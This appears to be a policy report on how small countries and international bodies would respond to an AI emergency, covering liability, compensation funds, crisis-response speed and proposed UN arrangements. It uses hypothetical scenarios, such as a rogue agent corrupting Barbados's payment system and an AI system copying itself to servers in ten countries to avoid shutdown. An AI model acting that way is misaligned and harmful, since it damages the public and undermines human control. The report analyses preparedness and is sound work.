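Suppose an AI agent breaks into the main payment system in Barbados two days before payday. It corrupts the records of who has paid whom and locks out the operators. Cards stop working, and employers cannot pay wages. The waiting times below are rough estimates because no international scheme sets response times for requests for help in such a case.

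| Whom Barbados asks | What it could get | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| The system's supplier and a security company | Engineers, at first by remote link | Hours with a contract already in place; days without one |
| AI developers | A search of their records, and suspension of the attacker's account | Hours, if the attacker used a model that the developer hosts |
| The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada | Advice, intelligence about the attacker and perhaps a team | A day for advice; several days or more for a team |
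| The Caribbean Community and the Organization of American States | Technical advice, and contacts in neighbouring countries | Hours to days, with few staff to send |
| The International Monetary Fund | A loan, if the outage drains the country's foreign currency | Weeks |
| The EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Nothing, because Barbados is not eligible | None |

Most of the early help would come from companies that Barbados pays. Friendly governments would probably help too, as Australia did when an attack crippled Vanuatu's government networks in 2022. But they would have no duty to help, and each might be busy if the same attack had reached its own banks.

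Barbados's recovery would depend mainly on whether it had recent backups that the attacker could not reach, because even good engineers could not rebuild records with no surviving copy. For the first few days, people would need cash, and the central bank would need a plan for distributing it.

Costa Rica had a similar experience in 2022, although a ransomware gang was responsible and AI was not known to be involved. The World Bank study *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* says the attack crippled more than 20 government agencies, including the finance ministry, and lasted nearly two months. It estimates the cost at 2.4% of the country's annual economic output. In March 2023, eleven months after the attack began, the United States announced $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's defences against future cyberattacks, which was too late to help with this one.

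Barbados could shorten the wait for help by signing agreements before an attack. Lawyers would need weeks to negotiate terms on immunity, access to servers and confidentiality from scratch, but the nuclear convention already contains suitable wording.

### The capacity gap

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, compared the number of incident response teams in rich and poor countries, but the comparison does not quite match its source, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The World Bank does count more than 500 teams in high-income countries, but Gill's figure of six is the number of low-income countries with a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. Gill was therefore comparing teams with countries, and the six leave out any country whose team has not joined FIRST. The figures are also at least two years old, because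 the World Bank took them from *Digital First Responders*, a practitioner note by de Salins and Collett (2024).

About three-quarters of the roughly 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income still have no team in the association. Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* similarly reports that only 20% of low-income countries have full response teams.

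Membership in a network such as FIRST can help national teams in an emergency. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that national teams often gain international recognition through such networks. A Dutch duty officer who gets a call from Nairobi will act sooner if he can check that the caller belongs to a team he knows.

Comparing countries by income also hides how vulnerable small ones are. The World Bank counts Barbados as high-income, so Gill's comparison groups it with the well-equipped countries. But a country of fewer than 300,000 people can employ only a few specialists, and one long attack would exhaust them.

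Poor countries can build national teams, given time and money. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new ones in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic. According to the World Bank (2025), its support for the Kyrgyz team ran from 2021 to 2024. In Ghana, the Bank helped set up a contact point for reporting cybercrime, which people have used more than 50,000 times.

### The proposed capacity-building fund

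Guterres wants a global fund to help developing countries use AI. UN News (2026) reported that in New Delhi in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. He wants the money to go towards skills, data and affordable computing power.

The appeal was still short of money in November. Berliner Zeitung reported that the hosts' declaration at the Bridgetown summit sought about $3 billion in initial pledges but named no donors. The declaration urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips.

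The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. These centres cooperate on building AI capacity. They could train response teams and run exercises, but nothing in the announcements suggests that they would send anyone to an emergency.

The fund would not pay for emergencies or damage either. $3 billion split equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, would be about $22 million each. That could pay for a good response team for several years if governments did not spend it all on computing power. Donors should reserve a share for incident response, because a country that adds AI services without adding people to defend them may become more exposed.

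### Making a responsible state pay

A state that commits an internationally wrongful act must make full reparation, which means restoring the earlier situation where it can and paying for the remaining loss. If a foreign intelligence service had attacked the payment system, Barbados could claim the cost of repairs and the income its people lost.

To claim compensation from another state, Barbados would first have to establish that the state was responsible, and then find a court to hear the case. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and China has not given any, so Barbados probably could not sue either of them there.

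A country that wins a compensation ruling may wait a long time to be paid. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for the ships and sailors lost in the Corfu Channel. The two governments settled the debt only in 1992, for $2 million. Iraq paid about $52 billion for the damage from its invasion of Kuwait, but only because the Security Council took the money from its oil revenues. A permanent member of the Council could veto such a measure against itself.

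If a private company's agent had caused the outage by accident, Barbados would have to show that the company's home state had failed to exercise due diligence. Space law is stricter. Under a 1972 convention, the state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

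Under a similar treaty for AI, Barbados would not have to prove negligence. The treaty would also make the US government liable for every American developer's accidents. The US doubts that it has even a duty of due diligence in cyberspace, so it is very unlikely to sign.

### Suing the developer

*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. But experts told reporters that existing US law may not cover rogue AI agents, and Congress is drafting bills. According to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), victims might sue the company that built the agent, the one that deployed it or the one whose systems it entered. A single incident could lead to several claims.

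Barbadian victims would face further problems in an American court:

- The judge might decide that the case belonged in Barbados. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, a federal judge in New York sent the victims' claims against Union Carbide back to India. The company settled in 1989 for $470 million, and India had asked for more than $3 billion.
- Shopkeepers who had lost only sales might recover nothing. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue in negligence for purely economic losses. Many frontier developers are based in California.
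- If a criminal had used the model, the developer would argue that he caused the damage. The central bank would need the developer's own records to answer that argument.

Barbados would have the strongest claim if the developer had been running the agent itself and admitted what had happened, as OpenAI did over the Medicare portal. If an unknown attacker had used a model that anyone can download, Barbados might have nobody to sue.

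New EU rules make it easier to claim compensation for defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so the rules would not have helped a central bank even in Europe.

The companies have not offered to pay. At a conference in New York in early December, Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, called liability "a good question" and compared it to asking whether computer makers should answer for crimes committed with their machines. That comparison is reasonable when a criminal misuses a well-protected model, but not when an agent breaks into a bank while the developer itself is running it.

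### A compensation pool

Nuclear and shipping treaties avoid many of these arguments. Under the nuclear liability conventions, the operator of a plant pays for an accident whether or not it was careless. It must carry insurance, and victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. One convention, in force since 2015, adds a shared international fund and reserves half of it for victims outside the country where the accident happened. These schemes protect people only if both their own country and the plant's country have joined. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them in 1986 and paid its neighbours nothing for Chernobyl.

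The oil-spill system is a better model for AI because it can pay victims even when the responsible party is missing. A tanker's owner pays first, up to a limit and without proof of fault, and must carry insurance. If that is not enough, an international fund pays the rest with money it collects from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. The fund can also pay when nobody can identify the ship, provided the oil clearly came from a tanker. After the barge *Gulfstream* overturned off Tobago in February 2024 and its owner failed to come forward, the fund agreed to pay claims. The fund also compensates fishermen and hotel owners for lost income, which American negligence law often does not.

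An AI fund on this model would collect a levy from frontier developers. To claim, Barbados would have to show that an AI agent had attacked its payment system, but not whose agent it was. The fund could pay Barbados first and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

A fund the size of the main oil-spill fund could probably cover the damage to one small country. If Barbados lost the same share of its economy as Costa Rica, the damage would be about $170 million, and the oil-spill fund can pay a little under $300 million for one incident, including the shipowner's share. But that would be far too little for an attack on thirty countries at once, which AI makes more likely because one agent can exploit the same weakness everywhere. A $3 billion fund would cover more of the damage, and by Guterres's calculation the industry could afford it.

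Agreeing on who should pay the levy would be much harder. Developers of open models earn little from the copies that other people run, and Chinese and American companies would each refuse to pay if their rivals did not. Governments would also have to decide how much evidence of AI involvement to require. Requiring the developer's records would delay payments, but if governments required almost no evidence, the fund would end up covering cyberattacks that did not involve AI.

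Caribbean governments could start with a simpler measure, an insurance policy that pays once a national payment system has been down for 48 hours, whatever the cause. They already share a similar facility for hurricanes, which pays within 14 days based on measurements of the storm rather than a count of the losses. The new policy would have to require decent backups, or governments might neglect them. The payment would cover only part of the loss, but Barbados could use it while people were still waiting for their wages. Caribbean governments could set up the policy without the consent of the United States or China.

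## What makes international bodies act quickly

The UN Security Council demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait on the day of the invasion in August 1990, and it condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day. It took almost six months to pass a resolution on Ebola, and slightly longer on COVID-19. The Council had the same legal powers in all four cases, so those powers do not explain the difference in speed. International bodies tend to act quickly when a powerful government wants action and no other blocks it, and when an organisation already has the staff, money and procedures to carry it out.

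### Four emergencies compared

| Emergency | Start of the count | Collective decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Explosion, 26 April 1986 | States adopt the two nuclear accident conventions, 26 September 1986 | 153 |
| Chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria | Attack, 21 August 2013 | Security Council resolution 2118, 27 September 2013 | 37 |
| Ebola in West Africa | The WHO learns of the outbreak, 23 March 2014 | The WHO declares an international emergency, 8 August 2014 | 138 |
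| Ebola in West Africa | Same date | Security Council resolution 2177, 18 September 2014 | 179 |
| COVID-19 | The WHO learns of the outbreak, 31 December 2019 | The WHO declares an international emergency, 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| COVID-19 | Same date | Security Council resolution 2532, 1 July 2020 | 183 |

A declaration can take one meeting, but a treaty normally takes years, so 153 days was remarkably fast for the two conventions that followed the Chernobyl explosion. IAEA experts had already written voluntary guidelines on warning and assistance in 1984 and 1985, and negotiators turned them into treaty texts in about four weeks. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also needed to repair his country's reputation, and he had called for an early warning system less than three weeks after the explosion. But the conventions came too late to help the people already exposed to radiation.

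The Ghouta decision was quick because the United States had threatened to bomb Syria. Russia wanted to protect its ally, the Syrian government, while President Barack Obama was struggling to get Congress to support the strikes. The United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on 14 September that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The Council then endorsed the plan unanimously, although Russia and China had vetoed three earlier resolutions on the Syrian war. Inspectors began work in Damascus within a week.

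The main delay in the response to Ebola was at the WHO, although no great power tried to block action. The WHO had lost staff to budget cuts and usually left governments to manage outbreaks on their own territory. Some of its officials feared in June 2014 that the affected countries would see an emergency declaration as hostile, according to internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015. By the time the WHO declared the emergency, an airline passenger had carried the virus to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and almost 1,000 people had died.

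The WHO acted much faster on COVID-19 than the Security Council did, even though the WHO's advisers were divided when they first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. In March, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with the virus, and the Council took 100 days to support him. China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO, the United States refused, and the final text left it out.

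An organisation may decide quickly but deliver help slowly, so *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) divides a response into three stages: recognising the crisis, deciding on measures and carrying them out. It also considers how precise and binding the measures are. Comparing dates alone can mislead, because a vague appeal on day 10 may do less good than a binding order on day 30.

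In the Ebola epidemic, money arrived late even after decisions had been made. A study by the health policy researcher Karen Grépin, reported by Park on the news site SciDev.Net, found that large-scale fundraising began only after the WHO's declaration. By the end of 2014, donors had paid $1.09 billion of the $2.89 billion they had pledged.

The UN also had to create an organisation during the epidemic. The General Assembly approved its first emergency health mission one day after resolution 2177. According to the International Peace Institute's *Mission to Stop Ebola* (2017), critics thought the mission was too top-down at first, and it failed early on to involve affected communities and women's groups. It later changed its leaders and methods and moved more decisions into the field, but it was still better at providing operational leadership than at directly coordinating its partners there.

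### Chatham House's three crises

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) studied three earlier crises for Chatham House, using published sources and interviews, to learn when a crisis leads to lasting international rules. Their cases also help to explain how fast international bodies respond, though that was not the question they were studying.

During the 2007–08 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries lent to banks, guaranteed their debts and rescued some of them. Six major central banks cut interest rates together on 8 October 2008, 23 days after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could do this because each already had the legal power to act, and their officials knew one another and broadly agreed on how panic spreads between banks. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the damage hit all the major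 economies at once, so none could expect to gain by waiting.

The crisis also produced standing rules. Regulators now score the world's largest banks on how dangerous their failure would be, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. But poorer countries had little say in these rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House estimates that the attack cost England's health service £92 million and around $8 billion worldwide. Some hospitals shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice in time. Private security companies led the early response, working informally with Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre. That evening, an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering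 an internet address that the malware checked before it attacked.

A researcher stopped WannaCry by registering a web address, faster than any international organisation could have made a decision, but this depended on luck. The attackers had built in a way to stop the program, and the researcher did not know what registering the address would do. A skilled network of experts can find such a weakness quickly, but the next attack may not have one. WannaCry also led to few new international rules, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures.

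COVID-19 is their example of failure. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, while the WHO could not enforce its advice. Official counts exceed 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Again, experts moved faster than governments. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and 65 days later an American company gave the first trial dose of a vaccine based on it.

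Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crisis responses work best when they use institutions, experts and monitoring systems that already exist. They attribute the success of 2008 to four conditions that were all present at once:

- the harm affected all the major economies;
- capable institutions were already in place;
- experts understood what was happening;
- a few officials had the authority to decide.

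International bodies would probably find it easier to coordinate a response to a narrow technical failure in a field such as finance than to a broad breakdown with a disputed cause.

This conclusion is plausible, but three cases support it only weakly. The four conditions were derived from the same crises used to illustrate them, and only one case met all four. Comparing responses to the COVID-19 pandemic is a better test, because different bodies faced the same emergency at the same time. On 15 March 2020, the US Federal Reserve and five other central banks used lending arrangements left over from the financial crisis to make it cheaper for banks outside the United States to borrow dollars. Four days later, the Federal Reserve opened temporary arrangements with nine more central banks. The Security Council needed China and the United States to agree on a text, which took until July.

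### What larger studies have found

In her book *Time to React*, the political scientist Heidi Hardt compared how quickly four regional organisations started peace operations. She interviewed 50 ambassadors and collected data on 61 operations that began between 1991 and 2009, measuring the time from a request by the host government or the UN to the start of the operation on the ground. The African Union was fastest, averaging 3.8 months, and the much richer EU was slowest, averaging six months, according to Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014). The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States were in between.

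Hardt's explanation is that African Union ambassadors knew one another well and could bargain off the record, while their EU counterparts sat through long formal meetings. In her article *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, she argues from similar evidence that national interests alone do not determine what governments decide together. In one of her examples, Serbia threatened in 2008 to end an OSCE mission in Kosovo. Serbia's ambassador, who had become friends with other women ambassadors at a regular lunch, persuaded her government to let the mission continue.

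The review praises the book but identifies serious weaknesses. Hardt did not adjust for the type of operation, even though governments can approve a few civilian advisers much more easily than an armed force. She also largely assumed that faster is better, although a battalion that arrives early without enough rifles may achieve little. With only four organisations, it is hard to separate the effect of friendship from other differences between the African Union and the EU.

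In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) measured how long episodes of fighting in civil conflicts took to reach a formal Council meeting. They studied 276 episodes from 145 conflicts between 1990 and the end of 2016, and each episode reached at least 25 deaths a year. The Council met on Libya within six days of the 2011 uprising becoming an armed conflict, but took more than ten years to discuss Uganda's civil conflict.

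Fewer than 30% of the episodes reached the agenda, and the average wait was just over three years. The true average is longer, because the researchers counted conflicts still waiting at the end of the study as if they had reached the agenda that day.

Binder and Golub used survival analysis, a method from medical research that can handle cases in which the event has not happened yet. It estimates how each factor changes the chance that a waiting conflict will reach the agenda at any given moment:

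- If a permanent member of the Council bordered the country at war, the chance fell by 80%.
- A large increase in arms sales from permanent members to that country (one standard deviation) reduced the chance by 89%.
- An extra 212 civilian deaths in a year raised it by about 67%.
- If at least four of the ten elected members were allies of the country, the chance roughly tripled.

The interests of the UN Security Council's permanent members mattered more than the number of victims in getting conflicts onto the agenda, even though no member can veto the agenda. Elected members had more influence than many scholars had assumed. Conflicts reached the agenda more slowly when members' general views, as measured by their votes in the General Assembly, were further apart.

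*Selective Attention*, a study of the Council from 1989 to 2019, seems to contradict this last result. It found that conflicts in which members had opposing interests were more likely to get onto the agenda. Both findings could be true, because members who disagree in general may bargain slowly, while a dispute over one particular war gives some of them a strong reason to raise it. Both studies found that civilian deaths drew the Council's attention.

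These results come from civil wars, so the percentages do not carry over to AI, but the pattern should still concern a country such as Kenya. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, both permanent members of the UN Security Council. These two countries may want to keep their companies' failures off the agenda, as permanent members did with wars near their borders. A blackout that has not yet killed many people would also put less pressure on the Council to meet. Kenya could improve its chances by getting support from several elected members before asking for a meeting.

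### Why governments wait for one another

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it. Suppose ten countries consider setting up a joint team of AI investigators, and each $1 million they spend saves every country $200,000 in expected damage. Each million then prevents $2 million in expected damage across the group. But a country that pays $1 million gets back only a fifth of it, and it benefits from what the other nine spend whether or not it contributes. If all ten countries reason this way, none of them will fund the team.

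Some international efforts fail if any one country fails. If an AI system has copied itself to servers in ten countries and nine of them shut it down, the surviving copies can spread again from the tenth. Countries therefore have little reason to free ride, but each government still has to believe that the others will do their part before it accepts the disruption of disconnecting its own servers. If the tenth government lacks skilled staff, the other nine should send engineers, because diplomatic pressure would not make it any more capable.

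One person's success in stopping WannaCry protected everyone, even though most governments had contributed nothing. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer called this type of problem "best-shot" and the opposite type, in which everyone's protection depends on the weakest contributor, "weakest-link". An AI emergency could involve both, because one developer may be able to write a fix that every country then has to install.

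Cooperation becomes harder if nobody knows how much effort will prevent a disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory experiment about climate change, published in 2012. They put players in groups of ten and let each contribute up to 20 chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. The players could make nonbinding proposals and pledges beforehand.

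When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, groups usually managed to coordinate. A player who expected the others to give 135 could buy the last 15 for €6 and save €15. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player who bought it. With the five-cent payment, the player got back 20 cents for a chip that could cost €1. The chip was worth €2 to the whole group, so the group was still better off if someone bought it.

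In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was and found a sharp cutoff. With the payoffs above, it becomes worthwhile for an individual to buy an expensive chip once the uncertain range is narrower than about 16 chips. Slightly better information may therefore change nothing if the range stays wider than that, but a further small improvement could restore cooperation.

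In the 2012 experiment, uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference to cooperation. Mengesha, who applies this research to AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, therefore goes too far in saying that cooperation collapses when either the threshold or the consequences of crossing it are uncertain. The experiment's result is encouraging for AI policy. Governments may never agree on how many people a runaway system could kill, but they could agree on the point at which they must act together, such as an AI agent entering the control systems of power grids in two countries.

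An agreed trigger would still be weaker than the threshold in the experiment. The players knew that a shortfall would cost them €15, whereas a government that ignored a diplomatic trigger might suffer no immediate harm. The players also met for a single session with small sums at stake, while governments deal with one another for decades. Governments can reward cooperation and remember broken promises, but they must also consider voters, rivals and intelligence agencies.

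### What happens when officials rehearse an AI crisis

Officials have had similar trouble deciding when to act in simulated AI emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

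The ministers' fictional country had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, an advanced AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers could pressure the developer, but that meant admitting a failure of government and damaging a company they had promoted. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the ministers lost most of the influence they had just been arguing about how to use.

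The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine security problem, because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. They depended on the developer's account of its model's risks. They also could not tell which essential services needed help first, because national agencies had never assessed how exposed those services were to AI-enabled attacks. Participants concluded that they needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They disagreed over whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

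An exercise like this can reveal, before an emergency, that two ministries each expect the other to take charge or that nobody has the developer's emergency number. But it cannot show how long a real response would take, because the organisers set the pace and decide what information the players receive. A different scenario, such as a power grid failure with no known cause, might also have exposed different problems. The exercise had at most 60 participants, from three wealthy European countries, so its results are very weak evidence of how a government with few AI specialists would cope.

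The finding about slow negotiations needs particular care because the officials played members of one country's cabinet, so the exercises did not time real talks between governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an American exercise with a similar limitation, because the players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. A better test of international speed would put officials from several countries in separate rooms, give each group different evidence and measure how long they took to agree on one joint action.

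### Which conditions survive a counterexample

The historical cases and the research suggest several conditions for speed, but each has at least one awkward exception.

To act quickly, international bodies need agreement among the great powers, without which the Security Council could not have acted after Ghouta. They also need at least one powerful government that wants a response badly enough to organise it and pay for much of it, since governments that merely have no objection will not put money or political effort into one. No permanent member opposed action on Ebola, yet the Council still took 179 days to act. In an AI emergency, the United States might take the lead if agents had also entered American banks, but it might not if the damage were confined to East Africa.

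An existing institution also helps, as the central banks showed, but it does not guarantee a quick response. The WHO was 66 years old when Ebola spread in 2014. Koenig's *The Art of Collective Response in Global Health Governance* compares that epidemic with the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. Both reached phase five of the WHO's six-phase scale and should have led to similar containment efforts, but SARS killed only around 700 people. The WHO had weaker legal powers in 2003 than in 2014, but its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued a global alert and advised travellers to avoid affected areas without waiting for their governments to agree. SARS had also reached rich cities such as Toronto and Singapore, so powerful governments were already paying attention.

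In *International organisations and crisis management*, Olsson and Verbeek (2016) study how crises lead organisations to centralise decisions, using SARS as one of their cases. They examine how much time pressure officials feel and what legal rules were already in force. Comparing SARS with Ebola suggests that capable leaders can sometimes make up for weak rules, and that strong rules do little if officials are afraid to use them. Governments should therefore protect the head of any AI response body from dismissal for raising an alarm that later proves unnecessary.

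Clear facts speed up a response, but governments do not need to agree on all of them. Russia blamed Syrian rebels for the attack on Ghouta, and the United States blamed the government. They could still agree to remove the weapons because the remedy did not depend on who had used them. In an AI emergency, governments could likewise agree to request that servers be disconnected and records preserved without agreeing on who was responsible. Agreement on the cause becomes much more important when a remedy amounts to a punishment, such as sanctions on a company.

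Hardt's research makes a good case for personal trust, but trust can fail when governments compete for something scarce. EU ambassadors meet every week and their countries are close allies, yet in early March 2020 Germany banned most mask exports and France requisitioned its supply while Italy was asking for help. By contrast, Soviet and Western officials agreed on the nuclear conventions during the Cold War, when trust was low. Friendly officials can work out a compromise faster if one exists, but they cannot create a common interest. The same problem could arise if an AI emergency left countries competing for a few skilled engineers or for access to a safe model.

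Plans and triggers are probably the easiest condition to create in advance, but they are also easy to ignore. In 2014 the WHO had written criteria and a procedure for declaring an emergency but did not use them for months. The political scientists Herbert Wulf and Tobias Debiel found in 2010 that regional organisations often fail to act on early warnings. According to a summary by GSDRC, a governance research service, the most important reason is probably that governments are unwilling or unable to react. Some deliberately keep the organisations weak.

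Standby forces have the same problem. *Multinational Rapid Response Mechanisms*, a book on military units that international organisations keep ready for crises, calls their record disappointing. The EU has had battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers on call since 2007, but did not use them during the crises in Libya, Mali and the Central African Republic. EU governments must approve each deployment unanimously, and the countries that supply the troops pay most of the cost.

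A trigger works better if it starts an action without another political vote. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically after a steep fall, and the OPCW's director-general must forward a request for emergency help within 12 hours. Governments are more likely to accept automatic steps that take few resources and can be reversed. For AI, the first automatic steps could be to preserve records, alert every country at risk and convene technical experts. A shutdown that might disable hospitals should still need a human decision, though officials could agree beforehand who makes it.

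Having only one level of alarm can also cause delay. In 2014, the WHO could either declare a full international emergency or declare nothing, which made officials reluctant to act on uncertain evidence. Experts who reviewed the Ebola epidemic suggested an intermediate level, but when governments revised the rules in 2024, they added only a higher one, the pandemic emergency. An AI warning system should have a low level with few political or economic consequences, so that officials can use it while they are still unsure.

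Speed can also lead to bad decisions. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to punish terrorism and its financing, but did not define terrorism. Some governments then used broad new laws against peaceful opponents. Eijking (2026) argues in *Time frames* that expert advice produced to meet a demand for "timely" knowledge differs in substance from other expertise. Specialists who must answer within hours have less chance to test one another's claims. Emergency measures on AI should therefore expire after a few days unless a wider group reviews the evidence and renews them.

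### Why response capacity is underfunded

The fastest responses used people and arrangements funded in advance. Mengesha argues that AI policy will keep producing too little of this capacity. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models and setting conditions for their release. They cover much less about how companies, cloud providers and governments would work together after a failure. Even 99% reliable prevention would leave some failures, so society needs response capacity as well as prevention.

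Companies underinvest in emergency teams mainly because of free riding, since one company pays for a team whose benefits its competitors and the public share. Companies also keep their plans vague because a developer that says exactly when it would withdraw a model gives up room to bargain with regulators and may have to act while its competitors carry on. A trigger for action that is too sensitive causes false alarms and loses credibility, while one that is set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding, monitoring is reduced to occasional checks that don't warn anyone in time.

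This explanation fits the cases well, but it rests on economic reasoning and comparisons with other fields. Mengesha does not measure how much companies or governments spend on responding to AI failures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. Governments do sometimes pay for readiness, as with fire brigades, or require it, as when nuclear operators must prepare emergency plans to get a licence. Underfunding is therefore likely if nobody intervenes, but regulators could change that by making preparation a condition of doing business.

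Mengesha proposes a register of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans could get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could lose a deposit. Mengesha considers a global agreement unrealistic for now, so the register could start in one country or between two allies.

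The register would address the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, because each participant could see what the others intended to do. It would not by itself give participants the means to carry out their plans, and Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out. The authority would need to test the plans without notice, for example by calling a cloud company at 3 a.m. and timing how long it takes to find someone who can disconnect a server.

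## Proposals for a standing arrangement, and who favours which

Governments disagree about who should belong to a standing arrangement for AI emergencies and what it should be able to order. Some want a new UN body, and others would rely on plans agreed beforehand or on a coalition of allies. The United States and China have begun to talk directly. The US government argues that control of AI should stay with individual countries.

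### A new body under the UN

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing of the most capable models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

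Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 states and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November.

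Governments that sign the call commit to very little, because it is not binding and leaves open which capabilities would cross a threshold and who would decide. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is helpful because the IAEA inspects nuclear sites and relays warnings of accidents, and an AI body would need to do similar work.

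A UN body would most help countries without a frontier developer. These countries face the same dangers as others but have no authority over the companies, and many cannot test a model themselves. At the UN they would at least have a vote. Guterres said in February that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (UN India, 2026). He later said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, were new to such talks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

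Some developers also want an international body. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI argued in June 2026 that such an organisation should let the world coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". That goes further than the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call, which never mentions slowing development. OpenAI would benefit if the same limits applied to its competitors.

### Guterres's framework

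Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres asked governments at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year". The call he announced at the summit's close asked them only to "begin discussions". The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome.

The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent evaluation of advanced models, allAfrica reported. Countries would also get help putting these into practice. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted assessments that governments could compare and a way to share lessons from serious incidents. He did not want a single model for every country.

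Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. This makes it easier for sceptical governments to accept, but nobody would have to obey it. None of the published elements covers what governments should do during an emergency, so Kenya would still not know whom to call or who could stop the harm. Negotiators could add those answers in a short annex. Guterres's successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in 2027, is an obvious place to continue the work, although GDN Online reported that the first one was not meant to produce a treaty.

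Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to Cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced the laws they already have, with huge fines for companies and prison sentences for their executives.

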